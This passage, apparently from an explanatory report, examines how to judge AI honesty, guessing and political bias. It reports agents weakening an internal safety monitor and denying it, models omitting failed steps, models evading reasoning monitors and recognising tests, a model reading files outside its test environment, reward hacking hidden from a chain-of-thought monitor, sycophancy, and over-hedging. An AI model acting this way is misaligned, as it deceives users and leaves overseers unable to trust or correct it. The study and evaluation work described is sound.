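Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and list lying rates for ten. Of those ten, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63 percent of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6 percent. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 percent. No model whose results they show was openly honest in more than 46 percent of cases, because many replies were evasive or came from a model with no consistent belief.

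*The MASK Benchmark* also compared 27 models by the computing power used to train them. Models trained with more computing power were usually more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain some of the lower honesty, because larger models hold consistent beliefs more often, and a model without a belief can't lie under the paper's definition. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested scoring only clear lies against clear honest answers. Someone replied that the paper's appendix has a similar score, which drops the cases without a belief but keeps the evasions.

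All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones have outperformed them, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants. Scale Labs runs a leaderboard for the benchmark using a private set of cases, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the questions.

The method will stay useful longer than the scores, but a reviewer has to adapt it to judge a single answer. When the researchers checked 150 cases by hand, the automated scores matched their judgments 86.4 percent of the time. That is good enough for comparing models over 1,500 cases, but a reviewer with one case should read the replies personally instead of relying on automated scoring.

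The neutral question must also keep the facts the same. Ren and colleagues avoided pressure prompts containing phrases like "new evidence suggests", because these might change what the model believes instead of pressuring it to contradict that belief. The same problem arises in ordinary conversations, where a user's message often contains both a wish and some information.

A model can lie in the benchmark's sense without breaking a norm against deceiving the user. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later paper that uses the benchmark, lists its six kinds of pressure. In one, the model is asked to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and in another it is asked to write disinformation. A user who asks for false text is not deceived by it, though the model may break a different norm by helping to deceive others. The kind called "doubling down"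 comes closer to breaking the norm against deceiving the user, because the model has stated a falsehood and then has to confirm or correct it.

Reviewers can also ask the model whether it lied. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o this, using a follow-up question meant to take it out of the role it had been playing. Its replies matched their scoring in 83.6 percent of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest. An admission is therefore useful supporting evidence, but about one reply in six didn't match, so an admission alone isn't enough to decide a case.

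### Whether a guess is an error or a breach

A model can sound certain even when it has no consistent belief. The honesty benchmark does not count this as lying, but the question about unfounded confidence is meant to identify it.

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, measures something close to it with *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions in six domains. An AI system wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The firm's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know.

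By this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly and GPT-6.2 Sol on 55 percent, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October the firm had reported 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

Astra's rate of 59 percent counts only the questions it did not get right, so most of its answers could still be correct. Suppose a model gets 65 questions out of 100 right and answers 59 percent of the other 35 wrongly. It gives about 21 wrong answers and declines to answer 14 times. A model that gets only 30 right and answers 30 percent of the other 70 wrongly also gives 21 wrong answers, though its rate is about half as high. Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on the test.

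A low rate doesn't imply knowledge either. On one version of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

OpenAI also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI gave the rate as 4.2 percent in its September launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2 percent a few hours later. OpenAI described the changes as fixes, made so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. Neither number is comparable to the 59 percent for the newer Astra, because the tests differ.

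Whether a guess is a breach depends on the model's basis for it. The firm's rate counts every wrong answer as a guess, but an answer that the model would give every time because its training data were wrong is a mistake. If the model has no settled answer and still states one as fact, it breaks the norm of being truthful about its own uncertainty. This resembles the recklessness that counts as bad faith for a judge in California.

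Training that rewards guessing explains why models guess and is a reason to hold developers responsible, but it does not make a guess honest. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it noted that if a benchmark rewards correct answers and does not penalise wrong ones, models score better by attempting every question, and companies have a reason to train them to do so. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4 percent suggests that a current model can hold back, though it might hold back too much. The rate alone does not show how many correct answers it withheld.

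Another objection is that people often want a best guess, but an assistant can give one and also say that it is unsure. Artificial Analysis accepts the objection for some work, such as coding new features, where a failed attempt can still be useful. "Probably May 1, but I'm not sure" is a useful answer, and if the date is wrong, the assistant has only made a mistake. It commits a breach if it leaves out the doubt when the user is likely to act on the answer.

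The reviewer can ask the same question several times in separate conversations to tell a guess from a mistaken belief. Widely varying answers mean the model had no basis for certainty. Consistent answers suggest a mistaken belief, but a model can also invent the same thing repeatedly. The reviewer should therefore ask for a source and check that it exists.

### Denials and omissions by OpenAI's agents

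A model's reports about its own work are some of the most useful evidence. ABC News reported that OpenAI disclosed two cases on October 20, 2026, including the one in which an agent removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. In both cases, agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring. *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the agents were doing coding work inside the company and that OpenAI did not consider the cases its most severe.

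A reviewer should judge the weakened monitoring and the denial separately. An agent that misunderstands the scope of an instruction can do something serious by mistake, and OpenAI's suggestion of "benign" over-persistence fits the weakened monitoring fairly well. Over-persistence might lead an agent to remove whatever is in the way of its task, but it does not explain the false denial afterward.

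A false denial can also have an innocent explanation. On a long task, an agent may no longer have the record of an earlier step when someone asks about it. If it then denies the step without checking, it is being careless and overconfident, but not concealing anything. OpenAI could test this by looking at what information the agent had when it answered. If the agent had the record of the change, the denial is a breach, whatever the reason for the change.

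OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour, and Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, also reported that the cause was still unknown. This is a case for recording the cause as unknown, because calling the behaviour benign would end the search too early and nobody had established that it was deliberate.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The resulting report looks complete, so the user has no reason to look for a gap. The honesty benchmark would miss these omissions because it covers only false statements.

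OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the models, includes a test called "Blocker Deception". The name suggests that OpenAI regards at least some of these omissions as deceptive. But a plausible innocent explanation is that the models have learned to be brief, and leave out obstacles along with other details. OpenAI advertises that both models use less text than before to do their work. There is some evidence for this explanation in Sol's case. Artificial Analysis found that Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software code, because it more often left out key facts.

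A model that omits things to be brief, rather than to conceal them, should drop good and bad news of equal importance at about the same rate. If a model's reports describe three successful steps in detail and omit only the one that failed, brevity is not a good explanation.

OpenAI has substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Similarly, Ren and colleagues raised the honesty scores of two older Llama models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points by placing a request for honest and truthful answers before each test case. When an instruction works, that is evidence that the model was able to report the obstacle, but it doesn't explain why the model needed the instruction.

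### When a model suspects a test

Asking again is informative only if the model treats the repeated question like the original, which is becoming harder to assume. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects future versions always to know when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course.

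The obvious problem is that a model may behave well only while it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledged this in September when it amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the results together with the evidence that the model recognised tests.

An honest model can also look dishonest if it suspects it is being tested. Suppose an assistant answers a customer carelessly and gets a date wrong. A reviewer then asks the same question in the bare, formal style of an exam, and the model works more carefully and gets the date right. By the benchmark's logic, the first answer looks like a lie because it contradicts one the model can give reliably, but the model had just made less effort the first time.

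A bad act in an artificial setting is also doubtful evidence because the model may have treated the situation as make-believe. Ren and colleagues kept placeholder names such as "John Doe" out of their prompts because such names make a situation look like a test in which nobody would really be deceived.

Reviewers can reduce these problems by reusing the customer's own wording and documents and removing only the sentence that might have influenced the answer. Records of real work are even better evidence, so the October cases are more troubling than a similar result from a staged test. If a model can evade monitors that read its reasoning, innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

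### One wrong filing deadline in five versions

Suppose a woman loses a lawsuit against a private company in an American federal court, which enters its judgment on March 2, 2026. She asks an AI assistant how long she has to file a notice of appeal. She has 30 days, until April 1, but the assistant tells her May 1 because it applied the 60-day limit for cases in which the federal government is a party. If she misses the deadline, she will probably lose the chance to appeal. The court can grant an extension for a good enough reason, but she would have to ask for one by May 1.

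The wrong date is the same in every version below.

| | What the assistant did | What the review found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relied on a court guide that listed only the 60-day limit, and named the guide | The same wrong date each time it used the guide | Honest mistake |
| 2 | Had her case file and the correct rules, but did not check who the parties were | The right date whenever it checked the file | Careless work |
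| 3 | Had no source, and wrote "Your deadline is May 1" | A different date in almost every conversation | Breach: false certainty |
| 4 | Answered after she wrote that she hoped to put off the paperwork until late April | The right date each time that remark was missing | Breach: told her what she wanted to hear |
| 5 | Found the right date on April 3, did not tell her, and on April 10 denied finding any problem | The right date in its notes from April 3 | Clear breach: concealment |

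In the first version, no complaint remains once she has the right date. The assistant had a reasonable source and named it, so she could have checked it. The developer should replace the guide and look for other people who received the same answer.

The second version is the hardest to classify. The assistant did not deceive her, but it skipped an easy check, much as Judges Neals and Wingate issued rulings that nobody had properly reviewed. OpenAI's norm of care covers this kind of failure in principle. But reasonable readers might disagree about how much checking a quick question requires, and if they do, the lack of a clear norm counts in the assistant's favour. They should disagree less once she has mentioned that her right to appeal depends on the answer.

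In version three, the judgment depends on how the assistant worded its answer. If it had written that the limit was probably 60 days but that she should confirm it with the court, the same wrong date would have been only a mistake. Instead it expressed certainty, although its answers vary too much to justify that, and she had no way to know this.

In the fourth version, the reviewer needs to read everything she wrote. If she had also described her opponent as a federal agency, the 60-day limit would have been a sensible reading of her message, and the assistant would have been responding to information rather than to her hopes. Her wish to put off the paperwork has no bearing on the deadline. The reviewer should still run her original message perhaps ten times, and then ten times without the remark. If May 1 appears in nine of the first ten runs and none of the second ten, the remark almost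 certainly caused the error. If it appears once in each set, the assistant occasionally makes this mistake with or without the remark, and measuring how often would take a larger sample.

The original error in the fifth version may have been as innocent as the one in the first. The breach began on April 3, when the assistant found the right date and did not tell her. It is still worth finding out whether the assistant could see its earlier notes when she asked on April 10. If it could not, it gave her a false assurance without checking, which is the fault in the third version and not concealment. If it could, concealment fits much better than any harmless explanation. On April 10 she still had three weeks to ask the court for an extension, and the assistant's answer gave her no reason to.

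## Finding a pattern in an AI's errors and choosing the response

The panel that suspected Judge Dehen of bias had only a few guardianship rulings to go on, and his colleagues had decided different petitions from different people. Nobody could ask him to decide one petition thirty times, or to decide it again with only the petitioner's country changed. A developer can run both tests on an AI assistant, because each new conversation starts without memory of the last. The developer therefore doesn't have to wait until a failure becomes "virtually habitual" in real use. Repeated trials show whether the errors go in different directions or mostly in one, and the two kinds need different fixes.

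### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Suppose the right answer to a question about a deadline is 30 days. One assistant answers 40 days every time. Another answers 20 days half the time and 40 days the other half. Both are always ten days off, so the average squared error is 100 for each. Statisticians split this figure into the square of the bias and the variance. The bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and the variance measures how far the answers spread around their own average. The first assistant's error is all bias, while the second's is all variance because its answers average exactly 30 days. Bias here means only a consistent error and doesn't imply prejudice.

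In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to study how AI models fail. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes show no consistent direction. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, on software repairs, and on questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question, with fresh randomness each time.

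The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer-than-usual reasoning were much more incoherent, although about as accurate on average. When asked one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions their errors were less consistent, though that trend was noisy.

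Averaging several answers reduces random variation (variance) but not consistent error (bias). The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, so averaging ten answers would cut it to about a tenth, while bias did not change. Averaging is less useful when an assistant acts in the world, because an action such as deleting a file can't be undone and repeated to produce an average.

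Hägele and colleagues treat failures dominated by bias as a sign that a model consistently pursues the wrong goal. A wrong goal can cause consistent errors, but in the filing-deadline example the consistent error was an honest mistake taken from a court guide, and the invented dates, which varied, were a breach. Separating bias from variance therefore helps a developer find the cause of an error, but does not show whether the error is a breach. It also requires a right answer to measure errors against. The researchers chose tasks that had one, and they warn that bias could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing.

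### Two tests of political even-handedness

Many political questions have no agreed right answer, so a reviewer has to compare how an assistant treats one side with how it treats the other. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) each describe a test of this. Both were published in late 2025, when the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025).

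| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics; each pair asks for help from two opposing sides | About 500 prompts on 100 topics; five per topic, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative |
| Grader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 thinking |
| What the grader looks for | Equal depth, engagement and evidence; separately, opposing views and refusals | Dismissing or inflaming the user's view, stating opinions as its own, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals |
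| Results | Even-handedness: Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% | Bias on a scale from 0 to 1: o3 0.138, GPT-4o 0.107; GPT-5 models about 30% lower than earlier ones |

In Anthropic's test, three detailed paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's would count as unequal treatment. Claude graded Claude's responses, which could bias the results, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample too. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise.

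According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 and Claude disagreed as graders when one reply in a pair merely observed that the issue was complex. GPT-5 sometimes passed such pairs, while Claude failed them for lack of substance. The ranking also depends on the set-up, because Claude was tested with Anthropic's standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini were tested with no standing instructions. The test covers mostly American politics and only one reply at a time.

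OpenAI's prompts are closer to the way angry people write, but the liberal and conservative versions are not equivalent. The strongly liberal question on immigration asks why "we" fund "racist border militarization", and the conservative one asks why the military isn't making the border safer, so a fair assistant might answer them quite differently. OpenAI found that strongly liberal prompts pulled its models further from objectivity than strongly conservative ones did, but differences between the questions could explain part of that. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so we can learn little from this figure about how often a political question gets a slanted answer. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argued that the details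 of OpenAI's paper did not match the company's talk of objectivity. Several of OpenAI's measures do concern the model's tone towards the user more than the balance of its content.

Anthropic has kept using its test. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6, and describes a wider review under way with three outside organisations. OpenAI updated its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* in October, but the page still refers to the 2025 test and gives no new scores.

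### Thirty unequal pairs out of 200

A score for even-handedness doesn't show which side was treated worse. Suppose a reviewer gives an assistant 200 pairs of mirrored questions, and it treats the two sides equally in 170 of them, for a score of 85 percent. In the other 30 pairs, one side gets a shorter answer, weaker evidence or a refusal. If the left does worse in 17 of those pairs and the right in 13, the assistant is careless but may have no lean. If the right does worse in 24 and the left in 6, the score is still 85 percent, but the split suggests a lean against the right.

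A sign test distinguishes these cases. It sets aside the equal pairs and calculates how often the other 30 would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, if each side were equally likely to do worse. For 17 to 13, that would happen about 58 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.58), so chance is a good explanation. Chance is a poor explanation for 24 to 6, because a split at least that uneven would happen only about once in 700 times (p ≈ 0.001).

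The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If ten of the 24 are rewordings of one question about immigration, the test counts one problem ten times. A split of 17 to 13 doesn't rule out a lean. If the assistant really disfavoured one side in 60 percent of its unequal pairs, a sample of 30 would reveal this at the usual 5 percent threshold less than one time in five. Even without a lean, the 30 people who got the worse answers deserve better ones. The reviewer should run each unequal pair again to see whether the inequality persists or was due to chance.

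The 24-to-6 result shows that the assistant treats the two sides differently, which violates a norm of even-handedness whatever the cause. It does not show an intention to favour either side. The training text may contain more good arguments for one side, the people who rated draft answers may have preferred that side's style, or a safety filter may react to words that the other side uses more often. Courts are cautious for a similar reason when a litigant's only proof of a judge's bias is adverse rulings. A developer can investigate further than a court by changing the suspect words or removing the filter and running the pairs again.

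An apparent lean may also come from the grader. Suppose the assistant treats the left worse in 15 of 200 pairs and the right worse in another 15. If the grader misses nine of the pairs in which the left did worse, and wrongly marks the right as worse off in nine equal pairs, it will count 24 pairs against the right and 6 against the left. It will still be correct about 182 of the 200 pairs, or 91 percent, which is almost the rate at which Claude and GPT-5 agreed with each other. High agreement between graders therefore can't rule out a lean of this size, and two graders that share a lean will agree even more. The opposite mistakes could hide a real lean.

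A reviewer can test the grader by planting faults in pairs of equally good answers. The reviewer cuts the strongest paragraph from the left-leaning answer in half of the pairs and from the right-leaning answer in the rest, then checks whether the grader notices both kinds of cut equally often. *Clash of Languages* (2026) improves Anthropic's method in a related way by recording which reply in each pair was more hedged or less compliant. But its two sides are "pro" and "con", so a reviewer looking for a political lean would still have to label which party holds which position.

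### What outside tests found

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test with quite different results (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The newspaper asked six models more than two dozen political questions, limited each answer to 30 words, and had a reporter mark whether each answer's arguments were left-leaning, right-leaning or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning ones in 3 percent. Claude gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent and never gave only right-leaning ones. Gemini presented both sides in 93 percent.

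Claude's result is consistent with its score of about 95 percent on Anthropic's test, because a model can help both sides equally when they ask for help and still take a side when asked a neutral question. Anthropic also objected that people normally give Claude more room for context. A 30-word limit does make it harder to include a second side, but Gemini included both sides under the same limit. Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers.

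The sign test gives little support to the claim that even Grok leans left. Schorr (2026), in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, reports that Grok gave only left-leaning arguments in 40 percent of its answers and only right-leaning ones in 33 percent. The published percentages fit a set of 30 questions, which would make the split 12 to 10. A fair coin flipped 22 times would split at least that unevenly about 83 percent of the time. Gemini's one-sided answers all leaned left, but on 30 questions that would be only two answers, too few to show a lean. The other four models' splits are far too uneven to be chance. The Post asked every question five times and found the results stable, so Grok apparently took definite sides that varied with the question.

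On transgender rights, Grok gave only the right-leaning side, which is also the public position of its owner, Elon Musk. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* took this as a sign that someone had deliberately intervened. That may be right, but one answer that matches the owner's opinion is weak evidence. A record of changes to Grok's instructions or training would be much stronger. The Decoder also pointed out that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus. In those cases, giving both sides equal weight would make an answer less accurate.

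In Sweden, researchers had six models write just over 148,000 texts on 107 issues before the 2026 election. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the models showed no clear preference for any party in parliament and usually landed near the middle. Grok was the exception on migration, crime and gender. The political middle differs between countries, so these results do not refute the American ones.

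The wording of a test can affect the result as much as the model does. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models a popular political questionnaire in 300 different set-ups and 14 languages. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions shifted with the language, the instructions and the format of the answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a single score combines the model's usual lean, its tendency to give answers that would please the presumed questioner, and any imbalance in the questions.

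A study of real accounts separated the effect of memory from random variation. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 American ChatGPT users asked the same election questions twice with the memory of their earlier chats on and twice with it off. Comparing the two answers without memory showed how much ChatGPT's answers vary anyway. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant shift. Two AI judges from different companies rated the slant. They found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, so most of the slant lay in emphasis. These results are preliminary. A test that uses only accounts with no chat history, as the developers' tests do, would miss this effect.

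Changing one fact can also show where unequal treatment arises. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models legally equivalent conflicts that differed only in the countries involved. Two Qwen3.5 models had the widest disparities. They rejected the scenario's premise for one country but not the other in 22.3 and 14.2 percent of pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8 percent. Leaving out refusals and rejections substantially reduced both models' disparities. Their developer should therefore examine why they refuse to engage before examining their legal analysis.

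### Matching the response to the finding

A conduct commission has a short list of sanctions, all against the judge, while a developer can repair the cause of an AI's errors. The developer should usually start with the smallest change that would repair it.

| Finding | Response | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer, right on most reruns | Correct it and tell the user | How often the error recurs |
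| The same error whenever the model uses one source | Replace the source | Other answers that relied on it |
| A lean that disappears when the instructions change | Change the standing instructions | Products that run without them |
| A lean that survives new instructions | Retrain the model | New pairs, not the ones used in training |
| A risk of serious harm before a repair is ready | Restrict who can use the model, or for what | Whether harmless uses suffer |
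| A breach that outsiders could not have discovered | Publish an incident report | Whether similar cases appear elsewhere |

More than one row can apply to the same error. A wrong medicine dose calls for immediate correction, and perhaps a restriction, even if the cause turns out to be one outdated dosage table.

New instructions are quick and often work. Harrison (2025) described Stanford research in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models. Many of the models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. But instructions only protect people whose product includes them. When Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, Anthropic largely addressed this by changing the instructions on its own website, and said it was working on a training fix for later models.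 Companies that build on Claude directly write their own instructions, so their products could still have the problem until those models are released.

Retraining reaches every user but is harder to target, and an improvement may have a different cause from the one the developer had in mind. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an experiment that controls for this. One model trains on political articles with labels that correctly describe each article's editorial perspective, and the researchers later ask it for "UNBIASED" writing. A second model trains on the same articles with the labels shuffled, and a third gets no labels. If the second improves as much as the first, the correct labels did not cause the improvement.

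Restrictions and incident reports suit cases where a repair is uncertain or the public has an interest in knowing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains both. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Anthropic limits the version with fewer safeguards to vetted users. The card also discloses that Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and reported it "for transparency", but an outside partner had seen it, which made it harder to leave out. A developer's reports deserve more trust when they include incidents that nobody else witnessed.

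### What a model learns from penalties

Treating every wrong answer as a breach and training the model against all of them would be a simpler policy, but the model might learn to hedge. Suppose training gives one point for a right answer, gives none for declining to answer, and subtracts points for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses one point, answering raises the model's expected score whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses nine points, as it might if the developer counted it as a breach, answering raises the expected score only when that chance is above 90 percent. The model would then decline questions it had an 80 percent chance of answering correctly.

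Some of that caution is welcome, especially about medicine doses, but it can also reduce the number of right answers. In Anthropic's results, Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, for about the same net score. Counting only wrong answers would have made it look worse. A grader can also mistake hedging for fairness, as GPT-5 did when it approved replies that merely called an issue complex. Training a model against that grader might produce one that scores as even-handed but gives no substantive answers.

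Concealment is the more serious worry. In March 2025 a team at OpenAI led by Bowen Baker reported an experiment in which a model could pass coding tasks by cheating. A second model read the first model's written reasoning and lowered its reward whenever the reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Because the penalty depended on what the reasoning revealed, training largely removed the plans from the reasoning, but the model kept cheating.

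That experiment punished real cheating, so it does not directly show what happens when a developer punishes honest mistakes. But the mechanism would be the same, and honest mistakes that the model reports are the easiest to detect. Suppose an assistant fails to delete a file in two training runs. In one, it reports the failure and loses points. In the other, it says the file is gone, the grader doesn't check, and it gets full marks. Training on these scores rewards the false report. The problem comes as much from the missing check as from the penalty, so a grader that reads the action log and takes more points for the false report than for the failure would push the model toward honest reporting.

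A developer can find a pattern in an AI's errors and choose the response only if it scores mistakes and honesty separately, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1. The company found that the model was less likely than previous models to falsely claim it had finished a task, but more willing than recent ones to say something it knew was false when its instructions asked for this and the harm seemed low. More training against wrong answers would not address the second problem, because the model already had the right answer.
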